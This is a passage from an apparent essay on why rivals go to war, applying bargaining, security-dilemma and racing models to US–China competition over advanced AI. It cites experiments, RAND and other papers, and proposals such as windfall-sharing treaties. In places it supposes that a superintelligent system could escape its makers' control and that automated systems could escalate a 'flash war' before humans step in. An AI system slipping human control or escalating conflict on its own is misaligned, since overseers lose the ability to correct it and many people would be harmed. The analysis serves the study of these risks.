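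Striking first might also give a side an advantage. In the equal contest with two prizes worth 1, each side expects 1 from peace. Either side would expect more than 1 from attacking first if doing so raised its chance of winning from 0.5 to above 0.55. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves, but they narrow the range of deals both sides would keep, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

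### A rival that may be arming in secret

In Fearon's and Powell's basic models, neither side chooses the coming shift in power, which happens the way a population grows. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. The other side's threat of preventive war gives the state a reason not to make them.

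Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails if everyone can see what the rival is building. In the two-period example, a rival that began to arm openly would provoke an attack and end up with 0.3. It could do at least as well by not arming, so the threat of preventive war deters it without anyone having to attack.

Secrecy undermines this deterrence. A rival that can hide its programme may hope to finish it before the leader finds out, when it is too late to prevent the shift in power. The leader knows this, and may strike without conclusive evidence. If the leader were known never to strike without proof, the rival could arm with little risk. But if the rival were certain to arm, the leader would do better to attack at once. Neither can therefore rely on the other's restraint, and some leaders will attack rivals that had no weapons programme.

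The earlier arithmetic suggests how often that might happen. Let *w* now be the leader's estimate of the chance that its rival is secretly arming. The leader attacks when *w* exceeds two thirds, so if its estimates are sound, up to a third of the rivals it attacks could be innocent. If each side lost only 0.05 from war, the threshold would fall to one half, and up to half of them could be innocent. A leader is more willing to act on weak evidence when it can attack effectively and lose little by doing so. Sabotage that looked like an accident might have this effect, since the attacker would lose much less than in an open war.

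The equal rivals stayed at peace because they did not know who would gain. Here the leader does not know whether its rival has a hidden programme, but it knows that any such programme would work against it. It therefore has less reason to attack than a leader certain of decline, but more than one that can see its rival is not arming.

A secret AI programme may be especially hard to rule out. Satellites can help outsiders estimate a data centre's capacity but, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* observes, cannot show which algorithms it is running. Ruling out a secret programme will become harder if developers keep their most advanced models to themselves for longer. The essay also expects commitment problems to be unusually severe, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the loss of trade and allies that ordinarily deters states from breaking treaties.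 It concludes that war over AI is more likely than its author had thought, whereas Burdette and Demelash judge the probability to be low in absolute terms.

Greater openness would do most to prevent war where it shows that a feared programme does not exist. It could make war more likely where the programme is real and too advanced for threats to stop, because a leader who had thought there was only a one-in-two chance of decline would then know it was coming. According to the essay on AI and war, openness carries this risk, but more shared knowledge of what each side's AI can do would probably make war less likely on balance.

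## The case that rivals seize power because they fear each other

A declining leader attacks because it expects to be weaker later. Two rivals can also attack each other just because each suspects that the other might move first, even when neither is declining, neither wants to dominate, and both would rather share power than fight over it.

A state that arms only to be safe can frighten its neighbours into arming too. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950, and the historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament at about that time. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts it with a householder putting bars on the windows, which need not alarm anyone except criminals. States rarely have such harmless options. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German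 fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain closer to Berlin. Germans could answer that the British navy held their colonies and trade hostage, whether Britain intended it or not.

### How sure a rival must be before it shares

Jervis starts from Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Now let two rivals choose between sharing power and seizing it. If both share, each gets 4. If one seizes while the other shares, the one that seizes gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both seize, each gets 2. A rival that believes the other will share with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from sharing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from seizing. It should share only if

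4*p* ≥ 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* ≥ 2/3.

A rival that thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will share expects 2.4 from sharing and 2.6 from seizing power, so it seizes power even though it would prefer that both share. Unlike the rising state in the commitment problem, neither side gains by breaking an agreement to share if it is confident that the other will keep it.

The more a rival gains by striking first, the surer it must be that the other will share. If the payoff for seizing while the other shares is *s* instead of 3, a rival should share only if *p* is at least 2/(6 − *s*). It has to be 80 per cent sure at *s* = 3.5 and certain at *s* = 4. If *s* is above 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would seize even if it knew that the other would share.

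Jervis thinks the harm from being exploited matters most. Suppose sharing with a rival that seizes means losing the country, a payoff of −7 instead of 0. The chance that the rival will share must then be above nine tenths, rather than two thirds, for sharing to be the better choice. If the exploited side keeps a little and gets 1, the threshold falls to one half. Protecting the loser can prevent a seizure because it makes trusting the other side less dangerous. Jervis's example is a proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country. The guarantee would have encouraged them to stay, since nobody would have needed to sell early for fear that everyone else was about to leave.

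American officials disagreed about how dangerous a Soviet lead would be when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead and could safely wait. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

### How small fears grow

The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a homeowner confronting a burglar when both have guns. Each is tempted to shoot first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this could happen to two rational people who understood their predicament. The suspected mechanism was a "multiplier" effect, in which a small initial chance of attack could grow as each side came to fear what the other feared.

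A simple example shows how fear could lead rivals to seize power. Suppose two governments are rivals, and neither can tell what kind of rival it faces. One in five possible rivals would seize power whatever happened. Another one in five is nervous, and will share power only if it is at least 85 per cent sure that the other side will. The remaining three in five will share if they are at least two-thirds sure. A nervous government can be at most 80 per cent sure, so it seizes power. The others can then be at most 60 per cent sure, so they seize it too. All of them end up seizing power, though only a fifth were set on doing so. If only one in ten had been set on it, the nervous governments could have been 90 per cent sure, and everyone else could have shared. Voters may reason similarly when they excuse rule-breaking by their own party because they expect the other party to break the rules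 first.

Technical errors can start the same process. According to Schelling's *The strategy of conflict*, a warning system can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse. A government can reduce both errors by spending more, but on a fixed budget, guarding against one makes the other more likely.

Leaders also misjudge how they look to others. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that no country had cause to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression. Jervis warns that leaders who think this way will treat a rival's objections as proof of bad intentions. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes this mistake from an imperfect view of what the rival is doing. Sparta might have regarded an Athenian naval build-up as a threat while Athens thought it was upholding the status quo and assumed Sparta saw it the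 same way. Better spying would not have corrected this, because the cities could already have agreed on the number of ships.

### Jervis's four worlds

The danger of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. A frightened state then has reason to attack, whereas if defence has the advantage, it strengthens its defences, which does little to frighten its neighbours.

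The armies and navies of 1914 illustrate the difference. Each side's generals believed that whoever moved first could advance far enough to disrupt the enemy's mobilisation. At sea, submarines, mines and coastal guns protected the ports, so nobody believed that moving first would bring a similar advantage, and each navy prepared to defend itself. Leaders act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, and the generals were wrong about it. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thinks that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

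The second variable is whether states can tell offensive measures from defensive ones. If they can, a state that only wants safety can buy arms that threaten nobody, and a state that buys offensive arms gives its neighbours a warning. Together, the two variables give four possible situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive measures look alike** | "Doubly dangerous": even states that only want safety have reason to arm heavily and strike first | States still alarm each other, but each can become safer without greatly endangering the rest |
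| **They can be told apart** | States can arm without alarming others, but an aggressor may still profit from attacking | "Doubly safe": states can protect themselves openly and spend less on arms |

Jervis also considers the idea behind political insurance, that fear of losing could lead states to seek stable agreements. Where offence has the advantage, Jervis expects the temptation of victory to make such agreements particularly difficult, because wars look quick, cheap and profitable for the winner. In the earlier insurance arithmetic, the gain from unrestrained victory is then large. Jervis adds that these are also the periods when rulers consolidate power at home, for example by destroying the feudal barons.

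### Where AI competition belongs

It is hard to tell whether a rival's AI is for military or civilian use. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where the two uses look almost identical and are built into the same systems. To confirm that a model had no military use, inspectors would need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner used it, which could reveal military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspections are less intrusive because nuclear plants are separate facilities that reveal little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

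AI can also make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so a navy could put missile launchers on an automated cargo vessel that looks like any other. Vaynman and Volpe think armed forces could also retrain a civilian drone network for combat in hours, whereas such conversions once took months.

Their argument concerns the line between military and civilian technology, whereas Jervis's concerns the line between offence and defence, and AI blurs both. A government that cannot tell whether a data centre serves a rival's army is unlikely to learn whether the army plans to attack with it. Some measures are more clearly defensive. Karl Mueller notes in the same collection that most precautions that protect AI facilities from attack add little to a country's ability to attack others.

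AI competition therefore belongs mostly in the upper row of the table, but experts disagree about which column. If the first country to reach AGI could disarm its rivals, offence would have a large advantage and the competition would be doubly dangerous. Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make such a strike reliable against a nuclear-armed state with well-prepared forces, so the defender would have the advantage. Mueller replies, in effect, that governments will act on what they expect AGI to do. As in 1914, they could behave as if offence had the advantage when it did not.

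How easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones can also change. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos but kept the space rockets above ground, so outsiders could easily distinguish them. Governments could offer assurances about AI in a similar way, for instance by running military systems on separate networks with distinctive hardware. Vaynman and Volpe think the leading states and companies would benefit from keeping military and civilian AI distinguishable, but expect the two to converge if nobody makes the effort.

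### First strikes in the laboratory

Real rivals usually have several motives, so it is hard to know how much damage fear does alone. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) tried to isolate fear in *Preemptive strike*. They paired strangers and gave each person 1,500 yen and a button. If neither pressed within a minute, both kept all their money. The first to press lost 100 yen, but cost the other player 1,000 yen and disabled the other button. If the other player was going to wait, pressing could only lose a player money.

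Almost half of the players pressed the button. In another version, only one player in each pair had a working button. That player had nothing to fear but could still have pressed it out of spite, and only 1 in 26 did.

The players' fear was reasonable. Assuming each had an even chance of being first if both pressed, waiting was the better choice only for a player who was at least about 82 per cent sure that the other would wait. Almost half of the players pressed, so anyone who correctly guessed this should have pressed too.

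*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the game with 176 Japanese students and lower stakes. Each started with 1,000 yen and could lose only 500 in an attack. By the same calculation, the threshold falls to two thirds, as in the stag hunt above. Only 19 per cent attacked, which made waiting the better choice. The drop fits Jervis's view that people can risk trusting others more when they would lose less by being exploited. The students had been sorted into groups by their taste in paintings, and they attacked members of their own group exactly as often as outsiders.

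In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let pairs of players earn money over many rounds. In any round, a player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all earnings so far, most future income and the ability to strike back. The attacker gained only safety. Up to 80 per cent of players did so, according to a summary in Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), *Arms Races and Conflict*. Abbink and de Haan found no sign that players were purely nasty, but found that they strongly feared nastiness from each other. Hostility fell considerably where players came to trust each other.

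The 2019 experiment added an arms race. In each of twelve rounds, players could buy a "rocket" for one Australian dollar, and a strike cost a dollar and a half. A player with more rockets could wipe out the other safely, but a strike between equals destroyed both. A strike occurred in 45 per cent of pairs, rising to 70 per cent when one player started half a rocket ahead, so that the two could never be equal. Most of these strikes came while the gap was still half a rocket. Seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace had opened a gap of at least one and a half rockets. This suggests that a narrow lead is more dangerous than a wide one, perhaps because a leader far ahead fears being overtaken less.

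Two changes to the game made players less likely to attack. When Abbink and colleagues let players with unequal arsenals bargain over extra money in every round, strikes fell from 70 per cent of pairs to 27. When the researchers instead hid each player's rockets from the other in the original game, strikes fell from 45 per cent to 10, because an attacker could no longer be sure of surviving. Debs and Monteiro had found that secrecy could cause war, but in their model it concealed a programme that would shift the balance of power, not whether an attack would succeed.

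Students in these games play for small sums and cannot talk to each other, call on allies or consult advisers, so their behavior is a poor guide to how often governments would strike. But the games do show that fear alone can lead people to attack, which the argument from mutual fear requires.

### Whether restraint can reveal intentions

Offensive realists, such as John Mearsheimer, conclude that states can never be sure of each other's intentions and must prepare for the worst. Defensive realists object that preparing for the worst is also risky, since it guarantees hostility with a rival that may be harmless. They think a fearful state can often show it is not greedy by doing something a greedy state would be less willing to do, such as cutting its forces, passing up an easy conquest or buying weapons useful only for defence.

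*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes the offensive realists' argument that a frightened state cannot convincingly signal peaceful intentions. Small, safe gestures prove nothing, because a greedy state would make them too while it waited for a better chance to attack. Any gesture big enough to be convincing would be too dangerous for a frightened state to make.

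The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed that there is always something in between. Suppose two governments play the stag hunt twice, and each thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other is merely fearful. In a single round, a fearful government would not share at those odds. Unlike a fearful government, a greedy one does better by seizing than by sharing when the other shares, getting 4 instead of 3. Everyone expects fearful governments to share in the first round and greedy ones to seize, and a fearful government will share in the second round only with a rival that shared in the first. The table shows each type's expected payoff over both rounds.

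| First-round stakes, relative to the second | Fearful: share first | Fearful: seize first | Greedy: share first, then seize | Greedy: seize first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Three quarters | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Double | 6.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 7.6 |

When the first round is worth a quarter of the second, a greedy government does better by pretending to be fearful, so the other side learns nothing from its restraint. When the first round is worth twice the second, even a fearful government seizes rather than shares. At three quarters, fearful governments share and greedy ones do not, so each side learns which type the other is. With less trust, the first round has to be worth less and fall within a narrower range. If each side saw only a 20 per cent chance that the other was merely fearful, the first round would have to be worth between about 22 and 29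 per cent of the second.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, mostly students, who played for money as either fearful or greedy types. As the model predicts, pairs of fearful players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were moderate. But they cooperated far less than it predicts. Even with high initial trust and the best stakes, only 54 per cent of these pairs cooperated in the second round. Many fearful players refused to take a first step that would have paid on average, and they remained more suspicious than the others after seeing a rival cooperate. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people do assume the worst, even though it is a poor strategy.

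Signals of restraint also do not satisfy a truly greedy rival. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of how they understood the First World War, and Jervis holds that this policy helped destroy Europe. Jervis later argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War either, as Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*.

Rivals who are driven only by fear can still cooperate to reduce it. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, pointed out that a country can cooperate with its enemies against surprise attack without giving up its own military policy. Jervis recommends inspections, and splitting a large agreement into a series of small exchanges so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. These measures take time, and governments that expect AGI within a few years may think they do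 not have it. The United States and China would also start with little trust. In the experiment, when initial trust was low, 60 to 80 per cent of fearful pairs failed to cooperate even at moderate stakes.

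## The case for racing, and the case that racing defeats itself

A state or company that fears being overtaken can try to make its lead permanent without using force, by building AGI so quickly that no rival can catch up. Racing need not break any treaty, and racers can tell themselves that they are only competing harder.

### Racing to win time for safety

The best-known case for racing is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected superintelligence to let its owners dominate everyone else. He feared that a dictatorship might use it to rule permanently, so he argued that the United States had to build it first. As Rendall and colleagues recount, he also thought that a lead would make AI safer. Unlike a country with a rival close behind, a country far ahead could use part of its lead to do extra safety work at the most dangerous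 stage, and could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that events would follow this plan. China would have to let the United States pull ahead without starting a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm it without intolerable losses. The US government would also have to want a safety regime, and a monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator at home. The plan is subject to the commitment problem because nothing binds the winner to use its lead for safety.

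### Racing to end the uncertainty

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a reason for speed that doesn't depend on who wins. She locates the danger in the "pre-AGI zone", when everyone knows that powerful AI is coming but nobody can tell how far the others have got. Early in the nuclear age, between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and stumbled into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the pre-AGI period, provided that governments could follow that progress through published test results and the size of each other's computing centres.

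Kreps also expects AGI to reduce tension between rivals. It could forecast the effects of a blockade or sanctions, and governments that ran their own simulations to common standards would disagree less about the consequences. Kreps concedes that AI systems can make errors, and that a state that becomes more open while its rival stays secretive may fall behind.

In the same collection, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, argues that speed is the danger. Companies sometimes used to hold finished models back for months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had only days or weeks. Brundage fears that governments will cut corners in the same way once they rely on AI for defence. One possible result is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before any human can step in. A fast race would also leave little time to learn how to manage crises. The superpowers took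 years to learn this with nuclear weapons, and set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis.

Kreps and Brundage assume very different timetables. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long uncertain period to shorten. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If that is roughly right, the uncertain period is already short, and more speed would mainly reduce the time for precautions. They also differ on whether racers would be open with each other. Kreps wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon. Rivals who saw it that way would have little to fear from openness, but also little reason to race.

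### When accelerating pays whatever the rival does

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models the choice as a simple game. Two countries are developing AGI, and each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that develops it first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*, from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If at least one accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and conflict.

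Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, whatever its rival does. If the rival is holding back, accelerating also brings the cost *c* on both of them. A country therefore does better to accelerate in every case when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and a cautious country has a 30 per cent chance of coming first against one that accelerates. The left side is then 16. The table shows one country's expected payoff for two values of *c*.

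| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| ***c* = 10:** hold back | 60 | 34 |
| ***c* = 10:** accelerate | 66 | 50 |
| ***c* = 30:** hold back | 60 | 14 |
| ***c* = 30:** accelerate | 46 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries accelerate and get 50, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. When *c* is 30, neither wants to accelerate if the other holds back, so they can avoid a race if they trust each other enough. A country should hold back if it thinks its rival will do so with a probability of at least 16/*c*, which is 53 per cent at *c* = 30 and only 10 per cent at *c* = 160.

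AI safety research can therefore leave both countries worse off. If it made fast development less dangerous, so that *c* fell from 30 to 10, two countries that had trusted each other enough to hold back would start to race, and each would end up with 50 instead of 60. But two countries that were already racing would each get 50 instead of 30.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. A country earns *C* per round if both hold back and *F* if it alone accelerates. If each country keeps to the pace it first chose, mutual restraint is stable when

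((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

In the example with *c* = 10, the square bracket equals 6. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in each round, restraint has to yield only about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is one in two, restraint has to yield 6 more. Two countries may therefore hold back while AGI looks distant and race as it gets closer. Restraint may also yield less than racing, since a faster developer can sell better products. The countries then need a threat to support their restraint, such as a promise to accelerate permanently if the other does, and the threat works only if each can detect what the other is doing.

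### Why a bigger disaster may not slow the race

In the RAND game, a sufficiently terrible shared disaster gives both countries a reason to hold back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Tan's two players are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. It is worth *V*, costs *I* to deploy, and has a probability π of being safe. If it is unsafe, each side loses *D*, whoever deployed it. If it is safe, the loser of the race gets a share *S* of its value. A player that deploys first can expect

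(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and a player whose rival deploys first can expect

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both expressions, so it drops out of the comparison. Going first becomes the better choice once AGI is worth more than

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

This threshold doesn't depend on *D*. If deploying costs 10, AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and the loser gets nothing, each side will deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, whether it would lose 100 or 1,000 in a disaster. But the deployer gains on average only if AGI is worth more than 37.5 to it in the first case and 262.5 in the second. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and this higher value the "suicide region". For instance, if AGI is worth 100 to each side and each would lose 1,000 in a disaster, a side that deploys expects to lose 130, but it deploys anyway because it expects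 to lose 200 if its rival goes first.

A more frightening disaster therefore widens the suicide region without slowing anyone down. Tan concludes that a limited accident, which many people hope would serve as a warning, would do little by itself to stop the race. It could even speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a government puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 per cent, and a disaster would cost it 100. The minimum value at which it would deploy an AGI drops from 12.5 to zero, so it would deploy one of almost no value just to keep its rival from deploying first. Each side can believe that the other is less likely to deploy safely.

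All of this depends on what Tan assumes will happen if a player waits. In the formulas, the rival deploys at once, its AGI is just as dangerous, and there is no outcome in which neither side deploys. Similarly, in the RAND game, if the rival accelerates, accelerating is worth 16 more than holding back, however large *c* is. The two models differ on whether the rival might hold back. According to Tan, this is because Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's model starts with the race under way. Tan also doesn't specify how long the players would wait, although in this model more time for research makes AGI safer.

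Whether the United States and China are racing is disputed. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they trace much of the talk of a race to American sources, including technology companies. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans act as though it already were, which means that leaders could make Tan's assumption of a race come true by believing it.

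Tan suggests a treaty that obliges the winner to share its windfall, a remedy that resembles political insurance. Raising the loser's share *S* raises the threshold for deploying, and if the two sides split the value equally, neither gains by going first. With the numbers above and a disaster that would cause each side a loss of 100, a loser's share of 40 per cent would be enough to make both wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. But such a treaty would face the usual commitment problem.

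A regulator could instead make the developer put down a large deposit and forfeit it for deploying AGI without a safety certificate. Only the deployer bears this cost, so it doesn't cancel out of the comparison. Removing the suicide region entirely would require a deposit of twice *D*, which Tan admits nobody could afford, but a smaller one would still make the players wait longer.

### When it helps to know how far the rival has got

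During the Second World War, American scientists hurried to build an atomic bomb partly because they did not know how far Germany had got. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere, and colleagues remained uneasy even after calculations showed that this was very unlikely. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb."

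This suggests that states should want to know how their rivals are doing, but what they learn may alarm them. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a model to work out when this knowledge helps. Two states with different research capabilities each choose how much effort to divert from speed to safety. The winner then uses the technology, and the more effort it put into safety, the less likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both. The paper compares races in which everyone knows both states' capabilities, each state knows only its own, or no one knows either state's.

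When capabilities become public, some rivals find that they are far apart. The laggard is unlikely to catch up, so both sides compete less and the risk falls. Others find that they are almost level and drop their precautions to win. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. On the scale that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 2, and more than 99 per cent when it is 50. Publicity makes the race more dangerous when decisiveness is high and safer otherwise.

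This puts a condition on Kreps's argument. Openness should help if luck and later effort still count for a lot, but it could make matters worse if everyone can see that the next small advance will decide the race. Tan similarly expects that a state can be careful as long as inspections show its rival is years away from AGI, but that a state that is behind and learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out its own unsafe system.

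The model also gives Aschenbrenner some support, since a wide lead can leave room for caution. But that depends on how much the two sides fear each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise earlier work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe as finding that a wider lead lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A plan to dominate a rival would increase both the lead and the enmity.

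### How the case for racing undermines itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument the racers' premises that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and above all anxious to survive. They argue that these premises make racing extremely dangerous.

If superintelligence would give its builder decisive power over everyone else, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a racer to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals may not realise what is at stake, which contradicts the assumption that they are well informed. It may keep the project secret, though this is unlikely because the data centres are so large. Or its rivals may think they can win the race themselves, in which case the racer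 cannot count on winning.

A racer that avoids war still has to control the system it builds. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, since otherwise rivals could keep up. Such rapid growth would also make control hardest, and a race leaves less time to prepare.

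Finally, the few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. An American project meant to save liberal democracy from China could end it at home. This ought to worry voters, but it may not deter the people who expect to be in control, and a ruling faction might even see it as a benefit of racing.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. As in the stag hunt, each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. But the threshold rises as holding back alone becomes more harmful.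 If that outcome were worth −10 instead of 0, a state would need to be 58 per cent sure that its rival would hold back.

In terms of the RAND game, Katzke and Futerman assume that *c* outweighs the gain from being first, while Abraham and colleagues leave the question open. The assumption needs support, because a decisive military advantage would increase the gain as well as the danger. Suppose a state cares only about survival, and values victory at 100 and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If both it and its rival hold back, it has an even chance of victory, worth 50. If it alone accelerates, its chance rises to 70 per cent, as in the earlier example, unless catastrophe strikes first. Racing is then worth more than holding back unless the added risk of catastrophe exceeds 29 per cent.

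This helps to explain why Katzke and Futerman stress three dangers. If war, loss of control and tyranny at home each had a 12 per cent chance of ruining the racer, the combined risk would be 32 per cent, just enough to deter it from racing. If catastrophe were as much worse than defeat as victory is better than defeat, a total risk of 12 per cent would be enough to deter it. People who disagree about racing may therefore agree on how likely catastrophe is but disagree about whether defeat by a foreign power would be almost as bad. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than red.

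Katzke and Futerman give their own example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. It would decide not to build if an agreement cut the 20 per cent to below 10, even if some cheating were still possible.

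They think such an agreement is feasible because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites could spot and that look different from those used for most civilian AI. Rendall and colleagues are less confident about the long run, since better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research, which might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail. Whoever won the race would then be more likely to know how to control the system it had built.

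A government may also reject the racers' premises and compete for a general lead in technology without expecting to dominate anyone. Katzke and Futerman do not object to this kind of competition, only to racing for superintelligence.

### When a state would pause out of self-interest

Katzke and Futerman argue for restraint without saying exactly how bad a disaster must be to justify it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate that threshold. In their model, each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. A racer that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but causes no catastrophe if it does. Roussel and colleagues measure the harm of a catastrophe, *C*, against the value of a safe victory, which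 they set at 1.

For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these results.

| | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, speed matters a lot | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, speed matters less | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent, speed matters a lot | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

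In the first row, a joint pause can last only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Protecting the loser halves that figure, which again favours political insurance. Uncertainty about the technology also encourages restraint, because a state has less reason to sprint if it doubts that sprinting will bring it superintelligence. This effect will weaken as AI improves and superintelligence looks more achievable.

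When one state is far ahead, it may pause while the laggard races. Suppose the winner takes all, speed matters a lot, and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused. If a catastrophe is three times as bad as victory is good, the leader will pause even if its rival races. The laggard will race, because that raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety could fail in this way.

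The right-hand column of the table contradicts Tan's conclusion that no disaster is bad enough to make a player wait. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues let one state reduce the danger by itself. In the first row, a state that pauses while its equally matched rival races still wins 18 per cent of the time, and wins safely. Pausing therefore cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent. If the catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction is worth more than the better chance of winning that comes from racing. In Tan's model and in the RAND game, one reckless player exposes both sides to the full danger, so holding back alone does not help.

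It is hard to see how a state that had really stopped its programme could beat one that was racing. If it couldn't, pausing unilaterally would not make anyone safer, and the right-hand column would disappear. The middle column would remain, so each state could still gain by pausing if it expected the other to do the same. This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, but it still refutes the claim that a moratorium is always against a state's own interest.

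Roussel and colleagues believe governments are coming to see a loss of control as more harmful. They point to open letters signed by leading researchers, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government rates the danger above the thresholds in the table. In Tan's model, growing concern doesn't slow the race, and it speeds the race up if each side thinks the other is more careless.

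### What players did in simulated races

People may not behave as these models predict. Katzke and Futerman cite a report by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. The facilitators saw players reach international agreements in many games, though the agreements were often strained. They also found that racing made the simulated world less stable and that cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

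These are the impressions of organisers who designed the game partly to teach people about the risks of AI, and players have much less at stake than real countries would. But the games weaken the claim that rivals in a race will never try to negotiate. Players struggled to make their agreements last, as we would expect from the commitment problem.

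## The case that seizure would fail or can be deterred

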